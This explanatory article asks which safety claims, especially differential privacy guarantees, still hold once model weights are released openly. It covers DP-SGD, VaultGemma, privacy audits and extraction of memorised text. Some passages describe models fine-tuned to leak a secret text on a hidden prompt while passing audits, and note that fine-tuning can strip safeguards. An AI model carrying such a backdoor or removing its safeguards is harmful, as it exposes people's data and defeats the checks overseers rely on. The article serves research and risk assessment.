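# Which safety properties, such as privacy and explainability, can be guaranteed when AI models are openly released

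## What does it mean to guarantee something about a model that anyone can download?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released language models this way. People run them on their own machines, adapt them to new tasks and share the results. Developers also make safety claims about these models, for instance that a model will not repeat private records from its training data or that it refuses to help with weapons. While a model is only on the developer's servers, the developer can keep working to make such claims true. After release, other people have copies too, and some of the claims still hold while others come to mean little.

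The parameters, or weights, are numbers, and a typical language model has billions of them. Running the model is called inference. A program splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights.

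Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Someone supplies new examples, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to those examples. This continues ordinary training, usually with far less data and computing power than the original run. People also compress weights to fit smaller machines, edit them directly, or merge the weights of several models. Each of these methods produces a modified copy.

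### From hosted access to a fully open model

Openness comes in degrees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, order the options roughly like this:

| Form of access | What people outside the company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
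| Access through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt a version to their needs without receiving the weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also study the training and try to rerun it | BigScience's BLOOM |

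Releasing a model's weights is the step that most affects safety claims. Until then, every copy stays on computers the developer controls, even when customers train their own variants.

Most downloadable models are not open source, though news reports tend to call them that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A fully open model is released with its training data, training code and records of the training run as well as its weights. Such models are rarer, but a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code.

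### What release takes away and what it gives

A company that hosts its own model can screen inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, check who its customers are, close accounts, and quickly replace the model or switch it off. These controls either sit outside the weights or depend on holding the only copy. A developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can easily disable them.

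Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. That August it published gpt-oss-120b as open weights. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. Hugging Face could take the page down, which would stop many casual users, but anyone with a stored copy could keep using and sharing it. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but only people who installed it would benefit.

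Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework despite having a commercial reason to play the problem down.

How much the lost control matters depends on who wants to abuse the model. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to strip out safeguards, and the largest models take serious computing power to run, let alone to fine-tune. But one capable person is enough, since that person can upload the altered copy for everyone else. (Closed weights are not perfectly safe either, because someone could steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.)

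Outsiders gain much in return. Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, which an ordinary API does not expose, and can test a developer's published scores against the actual model. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier. A hospital can run a model in its own building without sending patient data to anyone. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves. A downloaded file also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a hosted model may change without notice. However, Tse and colleagues concede that weights without the data and training code do not let anyone repeat the training from start to finish.

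### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because open models are capable. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that since January the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI compared them using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

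Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to find, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Both estimates may be too low. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that poor third-party hosting of open models may inflate the gap measured on private benchmarks.

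How far open models lag behind closed ones also varies by skill. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months depending on the capability. In cybersecurity, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, both examined the open model GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American systems. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a forecast that tighter export controls and defences against copying could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months.

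If lags of this size persist, an ability that a developer now restricts with filters and account checks will probably be available in a freely downloadable model within about a year, and some already are. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Open models are also widely used. In August, by Mozilla's count, they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

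### Proof, measurement and promise

Here, a "guarantee" means a claim that holds in every case covered by its stated assumptions, usually established by a proof. A proven property can fail only if an assumption is false, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the conclusion.

A measured result records what happened in a set of tests. Such results can be very informative, and they make up most of what is known about the safety of language models, but they do not cover cases nobody tried. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in *n* independent test requests. If its true failure rate were *p*, it would pass all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 1,000 clean answers support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This bound holds only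 if later requests resemble the test requests, so it does not apply to an attacker who searches for unusual requests that work.

A promise is a commitment about conduct, such as a licence condition or a pledge to fix faults. Its worth depends on whether the party making it can keep it. A developer can keep a promise to publish a repair for an open-weight model, but it cannot ensure that every copy receives the repair.

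A claim about a model can also be true and proved, yet impossible for outsiders to check. Differential privacy, for example, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any training outcome. The limit applies to the training procedure, but the published file is only one outcome of that procedure, and a procedure without the limit could have produced the same file. An outsider who extracts private records from the file has grounds to doubt the claim, but failing to find any does not confirm it. Even if the developer has a valid proof, everyone else must trust that the developer ran the procedure it describes.

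### Four kinds of claim

Whether a claim about a model still holds after release depends mostly on what the claim is about. Suppose a company trains a medical language model, Heron, on public text and letters from 200,000 patients, then publishes the weights. Let *w* be the published weights and *c* any change someone makes to them, so that *c*(*w*) is a modified copy.

An *origin claim* concerns how the developer made *w*. Heron's developer might state that it trained the model with differential privacy, so that no single patient's letters could shift the result by more than a stated amount. Later changes to the model cannot make this claim false, because it describes the past. Someone who alters Heron without having the patients' letters also cannot weaken the protection, because they can only rework what the weights already contain, and the limit already covers that. If the claim is true,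 it therefore protects those patients in every modified copy. It does not protect other people, such as those whose records a clinic later uses to fine-tune its own version.

Not every origin claim has such lasting effects. Suppose the company also removed all texts about nerve agents from Heron's training data. That will remain true of the original training, but it doesn't limit what a copy can later do, because anyone with the model can collect such texts and fine-tune a copy on them.

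A *file claim* concerns *w* itself, exactly as published. For example, Heron's developer might report that the file, run with named software and settings, refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests on a public list. File claims are the easiest for outsiders to check because anyone can download the file, compare its hash (a short code computed from the contents that in practice changes if any number in the file changes), and repeat the test.

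They are also the easiest to lose. Once a clinic fine-tunes Heron on its appointment records, it has a different file, which may refuse 990 of the requests, or 600, or almost none. The old test result no longer applies, and only a new test can show how the new file behaves. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

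An *all-copies claim* concerns *c*(*w*) for every *c* that somebody might choose. An example is "No version of Heron will ever give working instructions for a nerve agent", which a single successful modification by anyone would refute. Read literally, such a claim cannot be guaranteed, because someone could overwrite all of Heron's weights with those of a more dangerous model. Casper and colleagues also state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A sensible version of the claim has to include a budget for the modification, for example that no copy made with less than 1,000 hours on one graphics processor will give such instructions. Tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights, is a quantity of this sort.

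Even the modest version covers more changes than anyone can try. If Heron's developer hires specialists who attempt thirty kinds of fine-tuning and fail each time, those results don't guarantee that every other kind will fail. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes a similar test, in which OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its gpt-oss models and reported that the results stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That is useful evidence about the attacks OpenAI ran, but weaker evidence about attacks that other people will think of later.

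A *use claim* concerns what people do with the model. For example, Heron's licence might forbid anyone to choose a treatment on its advice unless a doctor has reviewed the case. The weights are identical whether or not a clinic obeys this condition, so no inspection or proof about the weights alone could show whether the clinic complies. Safety in use also depends on the surrounding system, since a careful hospital can put a badly behaved copy behind good filters and human review, while a careless one can connect the original file straight to its prescription system.

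The developer can only promise or request good use, but someone who runs the model may be able to offer more. For example, a hospital can make a well-supported use claim about its own copy of Heron if it logs every request and its software blocks any prescription without a doctor's signature. That claim doesn't cover copies run by other hospitals or clinics. Use claims that extend beyond a single installation depend on release decisions, hosting rules and law.

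## Can the people in the training data be given a mathematical guarantee?

A developer can give people in the training data a mathematical guarantee, but only by changing how it trains the model. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the method, differential privacy, in 2006. It limits how much any one record can influence the model, and that limit still holds after the model is released. The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "private model" suggests, and the method makes the model considerably less capable.

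### The definition

Imagine two versions of the training data for Heron, the invented medical model from the previous section. They are identical except that *D* contains a letter about a patient named Anna and *D*′ does not. Let *M* be the training procedure. It makes random choices, so it can produce different weights each time it runs. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of neighbouring datasets and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

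Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

*S* might be all the weights from which an attacker could recover Anna's diagnosis. Adding her letter can then multiply the probability of such weights by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. The same inequality holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, no letter has any effect and the model learns nothing from the data. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is about 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The δ term allows for rare outcomes in which the factor fails. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one of *n* records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

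An attacker can still learn something. Suppose a person already has Anna's letter and wants to know whether Heron trained on it, which would reveal that she was a patient. This is membership inference. If the attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of the letters that were not in the training data, then at ε = 2 it can correctly flag at most 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%, of those that were. A test that tolerates more false alarms can do much better. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZERO*, calculate that an attacker who starts with even odds could be right up to 88.1% of the time at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Both figures follow from the same guarantee. It rules out confident identification of most members, but it leaves room for well-founded suspicion. (Both are also ceilings for the best conceivable attack, and real attacks usually fall well short of them.)

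Recovering the text of a record is harder, especially when the text is hard to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success that depends on the chance of guessing the secret without the model. A single guess at a random four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. At ε = 2, and ignoring δ, access to the model can raise that to at most 7.4 in 10,000. But if someone could already guess Anna's diagnosis half the time from her age and prescriptions, the limit is 93%. To keep a single guess below a 1% chance of success at ε = 2, the secret has to be about as unpredictable as a random number between 1 and 739. The chance of guessing without the model has to account for everything else the attacker knows, which may include the rest of the training data.

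Differential privacy also does not limit what a model reveals about Anna through other people's records. If thousands of letters link a drug to a rash, anyone who knows that Anna takes the drug can estimate her risk, and could do so even if she had never been a patient.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient (the direction in which to shift the weights so that the model fits the batch better), makes a small shift and moves on to another batch. The standard private version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, changes this as follows:

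1. The program draws each batch at random, including every training example independently with a small probability. Any one example misses most batches, and an attacker cannot know which ones it entered.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length *C*. Without this clipping, a very unusual letter could pull on the weights far harder than an ordinary one. With it, no example can move the batch's total by more than *C*.
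3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every coordinate of the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier. The program then divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.
4. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and converts it into a single ε and δ.

Adding up a worst-case ε for each of many thousands of training steps would give a total too large to be useful. Modern privacy accounting methods instead track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. They also account for random sampling, which lowers the total because an example leaks nothing in a step that leaves it out. The resulting ε assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update. Someone who downloads a model sees only the final weights, which may well leak less than the stated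 ε allows.

A reported ε is reliable only if the calculation matches the training code. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), most practical implementations shuffle the data and split it into fixed batches, which is faster, but the reported ε is calculated for independent random draws. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so a developer can publish a wrong ε in good faith.

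### Why later changes cannot weaken it

Suppose somebody downloads the weights and applies a procedure *g* to them, such as fine-tuning, compression, merging with another model, or ten years of attempts to extract Anna's letter. Choose any result that would harm Anna, such as *g* printing her diagnosis, and let *S* be the set of all weights that lead *g* to that result. The harm happens exactly when training produces weights in *S*. The definition covers every set of weights, including *S*, so Anna's letter can raise the probability of the harm by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. If *g* makes random choices, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices, and the inequality still holds after averaging over them.

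This is the post-processing theorem. It holds however much computing power the attacker has, even if the developer did not foresee *g*, as long as *g* does not access the private data again.

Developers already use the theorem to build new models. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes a method that trains a teacher model with DP-SGD, uses it to generate synthetic text, and then trains a smaller student model on that text without adding noise. Because the student never trains on the private data, the teacher's privacy guarantee also covers the student.

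The guarantee does not extend to data that someone adds later, even if that data is about one of the original patients. If a clinic fine-tunes Heron without DP-SGD on files that include Anna's letter, the clinic's copy of the model may reproduce the letter, because the second training did not protect it. If Heron's developer runs private training on the original letters again, the privacy losses accumulate. By simple addition, two runs at ε = 2 guarantee only ε = 4.

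*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD is excessive for hosted models because it defends against an adversary who has the parameters, while a hosted model exposes only its outputs. With open weights, anyone who downloads the model has the parameters, so DP-SGD's assumption about the adversary is correct.

### VaultGemma, a private model with open weights

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma 1B, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, that it had used for its larger Gemma 2 model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences.

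The large batch keeps the noise from overwhelming what the model learns from the examples. For a given noise multiplier, each step adds the same amount of noise however many examples it uses. With a billion weights, the noise at VaultGemma's setting forms a vector about 19,000 times as long as *C*. A batch of 500 examples can contribute at most 500*C*, a small fraction of the noise, while a batch of 517,989 can contribute up to 517,989*C*. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model in a post also called *VaultGemma*, advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy.

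Google also tested the finished model for memorisation. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original. It counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced neither, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison produced some. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, this result means the rate for similar prompts is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. The test used plain prompts, but a determined attacker with the weights has other methods, and the proof is better evidence of protection against those.

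VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer as other Gemma models, and Google built that tokenizer's word list without differential privacy. The stated ε therefore does not cover anything the list reveals about the text used to build it. The risk is probably small, but anyone who claims the training was fully private should mention it.

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

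| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of a passage | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| ARC-Easy | Simple science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA | Recall facts | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

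Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer training recipe. Still, VaultGemma scores below GPT-2 on two of the five tests here, despite the advances since 2019.

Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, describes VaultGemma as the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy at the time of release. No larger one seems to have appeared by October 2026. Demand for VaultGemma has been modest. A July 2026 copy of the card shows 3,118 downloads in the previous month, while Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

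### One sequence is not one person

A differential privacy guarantee protects a particular unit of data, and the choice of unit matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's unit is the 1,024-token sequence. Google's software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the boundaries do not depend on who wrote a text or whom it describes. Sinha and McKenna explain informally that a fact occurring in a single sequence is essentially absent from the model, but that the model can generally supply a fact contained in many sequences.

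What protection remains for a person whose data fill *k* sequences? Remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal multiplies the limit by e^ε and adds another δ, which the later factors then magnify. The result is the standard group bound, in the form that *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives. The procedure is still differentially private for the group, but with ε replaced by *k*ε and δ replaced by

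δ · (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The next table applies this to VaultGemma's figures. The fourth column shows the largest share of members that a test with a 1% false-positive rate could find under this bound. The last column shows the same share for a hypothetical single release with bell-curve noise that also meets ε = 2 at VaultGemma's δ.

| Sequences (*k*) | Group ε | Group δ | Members found, standard bound | Members found, single noisy release |
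|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 | no limit | 98% |

At *k* = 13 the group δ exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. For membership inference, the bound is almost useless from *k* = 3. It remains useful at larger *k* for secrets that are hard to guess. At *k* = 5, an attacker's chance of extracting a random 16-digit number is still below one in a million.

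Thirteen sequences is not much text. A 1,500-word article about somebody fills about two. Google sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but it sampled some up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate unit. If Google sampled the article seven times, it would take up 14 sequences, and the standard bound would give that person no guarantee.

The true guarantee may be stronger than this, as the last column suggests. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that an ε and a δ are too coarse to give exact guarantees for groups, and replaces them with a full curve of the attacker's possible error rates. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) offers an earlier alternative, whose group bound is exact for bell-curve noise. Che and colleagues show that, when δ is zero, the usual bound on how much a model memorises duplicated records is always too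 pessimistic. But DP-SGD makes many noisy releases, and Google has published only the sequence-level figure, so anyone who wants the tighter figure for 13 sequences would have to calculate it from the training settings.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by making each person, rather than each letter, the unit of privacy. Sinha and McKenna recommend this user-level privacy wherever the data map clearly to people. For Heron, the developer would sample patients instead of letters and clip the combined gradient from all of one patient's letters. Anna would then have the full ε = 2 protection whether she had one letter or forty. That protection would not cover her sister's letters, which might mention Anna's hereditary illness. User-level privacy is harder to apply to web text because nobody has a reliable list of which passages concern which people.

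### Why nobody can read ε from the weights

A downloaded model is only one of the possible outcomes of training, so measuring ε directly would require training the model many times, both with and without each record that might matter. Even a few repeats are too expensive for a large language model.

Privacy auditors use planted examples instead. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prompted a Gemma model to write unusual but readable texts, known as canaries. They mixed 3,000 of them into a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, held back another 3,000 and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Then they scored each canary by how much more probable it had become after fine-tuning. If the model has memorised its training data, the canaries it trained on will score higher than those it never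 saw. (The main results concern models without differential privacy, so they show how sensitive the test is and do not check a proof.)

An auditor can use such scores to calculate a lower bound on ε. Suppose a threshold catches 30% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Leaving aside δ and sampling error, e^ε must then be at least about 30, so ε is at least 3.4. A developer that claimed ε = 2 has a bug or has made a false claim. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) explains that finding such faults is the main purpose of auditing.

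A weak result proves much less, because a stronger test or a more exposed record might have revealed more. An audit therefore gives only a lower bound on ε, and that bound is often very low. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), one set of image-classifier runs had a proven upper bound of 8, but the average audit result was 0.392. With a proven upper bound of 2, the average was 0.146. A different audit procedure gave higher figures, but the gap between audited and proven values remains large. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds close to zero for every canary design at ε = 1, with wide variation between runs.

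Someone who only downloads the weights cannot run this kind of audit. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains that the auditor must be able to insert samples into the training data. By the time the weights are released, training has finished. An outsider can still search for memorised text, but a high score is hard to interpret without a randomly chosen set of examples that were left out of training.

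A dishonest developer could also train a model to pass privacy audits while still leaking data. Che and colleagues fine-tuned billion-parameter models to reproduce a secret text verbatim when given one reserved prompt, and standard audits found nothing wrong. Those audits measure the probability the model assigns to the secret text in its usual context, but a different prompt triggered the leak. This attack requires control of the training run, which a developer has. Without a cryptographic proof that the private training took place, the public has to trust the ε that the developer reports.

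### What privacy costs

Some of the cost comes from the mathematics of DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk studied one pass through the data with *M* updates, under the usual assumption that the attacker sees every update. They proved that at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln *M*), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln *M*)).

Here κ measures how far the best attacker's error rates are from those of random guessing. With 390 updates, the noise multiplier must be at least 0.29, or else an attacker who starts with even odds can be right about 72% of the time. More data barely helps, because this minimum falls extremely slowly as *M* grows and is still 0.17 with 23 million updates.

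At this floor, an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes through the training data with batches of 128. The accuracy of a text classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. Meeting the floor is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. The image classifier's ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25, so it had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

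VaultGemma is consistent with this result. The minimum noise for a training run of its length is roughly 0.2, and Google used 0.61. Training could tolerate this much noise because the batches were thousands of times larger than those in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Ertan and van Dijk blame the assumption of an all-seeing attacker more than the algorithm, and they do not conclude that private learning is infeasible. A weaker assumption about the attacker might permit less noise, and it would be realistic for open weights because downloaders never see the intermediate updates.

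Factual accuracy also suffers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J's original training data was collected. The model wrote an article from each title, and the researchers used another model to check its claims against the real article. On the AI topics, the checker accepted 37.7% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had not measurably improved its accuracy on these topics. The drop on science was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%. Human raters who checked 30 of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

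VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B, a related model, scored 51.9% and 50.4%. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was trained before any of them were published.

Ramesh and colleagues then invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each one appeared. Trained without differential privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass. At ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60 occurrences per pass, or 900 in total. This was a small model on a small dataset, and VaultGemma's 11% on TriviaQA shows that a model can learn some facts at ε = 2 when batches are huge. But the conflict between protecting privacy and learning rare facts follows from the definition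 of differential privacy. DP-SGD cannot distinguish Anna's diagnosis from the only published description of a rare disease, so it suppresses both because they are rare. This is a serious drawback for a medical model, and the private models tended to make false statements instead of omitting what they hadn't learned.

### Private fine-tuning and "public" text

Most developers who want both privacy and capability start with an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data, which is cheaper than using it throughout training. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that suggests code to programmers. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of facts from pretraining after this kind of fine-tuning.

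The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. If Heron's developer builds on an ordinary open model, the proven limit applies to the patients but not to the people in the base model's web text. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create a "false sense of security", because private fine-tuning does not erase what the base model has already memorised, and open weights make it easier to extract. If some of the patients' letters had leaked onto the web and into the base model's training data, the fine-tuning guarantee would not cover that earlier exposure. Few developers can rule this out, since most open-weight models are released without a description of their training data.

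In *PACZERO*, Ertan and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method with a different kind of guarantee. The method trains on a secretly drawn half of a pool of records and reduces each update to a single bit. In its strictest version, the released model carries no information about which half the developer used, so a membership test does no better than a coin toss. On two standard language tasks, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, it scored within 2 points of the same kind of training without privacy protection. However, the guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows the whole pool, and it hides only which of those records were used. It therefore doesn't protect people when merely being in the pool is sensitive, as with a hospital's patient list.

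Private fine-tuning on an ordinary base model rests on the assumption that web text is public and needs no protection. One defense is that an attacker could find the same text with a search engine, so a model that repeats it adds little harm. But some people appear on the web because someone else posted about them or a database leaked, and others wrote for a small forum and never expected a wider audience. The VaultGemma report acknowledges that web-scale data can contain sensitive information despite filtering. Open release makes the problem worse, because a person may get a web page taken down but cannot remove its text from weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

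Private pretraining only partly answers this objection. It protects a home address that appears in one forum post. But if fifty sites have copied the address, it appears in fifty training sequences, and the standard bound for VaultGemma gives no guarantee for information that appears in thirteen or more.

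## What do ordinary open weights and open datasets reveal about people?

Hardly any open-weight model comes with a proof like VaultGemma's. Developers train most models on trillions of words of web text without limiting what any one passage can contribute, and the models memorise some of it. To measure how much memorised text a model will reproduce, researchers often use published books, because they can compare the output with a known original without exposing anyone's private information.

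### The 50-token test

*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of extractable memorisation. A training passage is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. By convention, the match must be at least 50 tokens long, a little under 40 words.

In the usual test, which Google also used on VaultGemma, the tester already has the first 50 tokens of a passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model can produce the next 50 (the suffix). In Anna's case, the tester would be like a former employer who has the first half of her hospital letter and wants the rest.

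Models normally pick tokens with some randomness, so one attempt may fail where another succeeds. Someone with the weights can skip the attempts. They run the model once over the full 100 tokens and read off the probability it gives to each true token, given everything before it. Multiplying the last 50 of these gives the chance of reproducing the whole suffix:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then *p* = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% per attempt. The chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops below one half at *n* = 135. A person running the model on their own computer can make that many attempts without anyone noticing.

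The calculation is also far more sensitive than sampling. By the 3/*n* rule from the first section, a tester who can only sample needs about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a suffix that appears once in 1,000, while one with the weights can calculate the suffix's exact probability in one run.

### What the books show

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that several developers trained on. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This requires the model to give the true tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

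Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, on average, only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages, but the share varied enormously between books. The table shows how much of each book's text falls in at least one suffix that the model had the stated chance of reproducing per attempt.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
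| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it generated a nearly perfect copy of the book from the first few words of the opening chapter.

The passages Cooper and colleagues extracted almost certainly came from training, because a model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens of ordinary prose. They checked this with books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every suffix had less than a 10⁻¹³% chance of appearing, which is 12 orders of magnitude below their threshold.

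A model with a low average rate of memorisation may therefore still have memorised a particular person's text. Models seem to memorise text largely because it is repeated in their training data. Fans have copied *Harry Potter* all over the web, while most people's details appear on a handful of pages. The people most exposed are probably those whose information others have copied, for example after a database leak or a viral post. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B memorised far less than the 70B version, although both were trained on the same books.

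### Recovering data from later training

Fine-tuning data is at greater risk than pretraining data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a fine-tuning set may take up less than a gigabyte, while the largest models occupy terabytes. A model can easily store a set that small, even if it cannot store all of its pretraining data. Developers also tend to train on the fine-tuning set several times, and it may contain customer records or real conversations.

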